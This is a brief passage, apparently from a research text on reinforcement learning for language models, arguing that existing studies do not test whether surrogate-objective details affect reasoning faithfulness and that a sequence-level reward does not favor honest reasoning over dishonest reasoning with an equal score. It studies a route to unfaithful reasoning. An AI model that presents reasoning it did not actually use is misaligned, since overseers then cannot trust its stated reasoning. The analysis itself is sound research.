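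None of these studies changes the surrogate while holding the reward fixed and then measures faithfulness. Staleness, clipping or the importance ratio could therefore affect faithfulness, but these studies do not test it. The effect of the reward is easier to predict. If two answers earn the same score, the sequence-level objective does not favor the one with honest reasoning.
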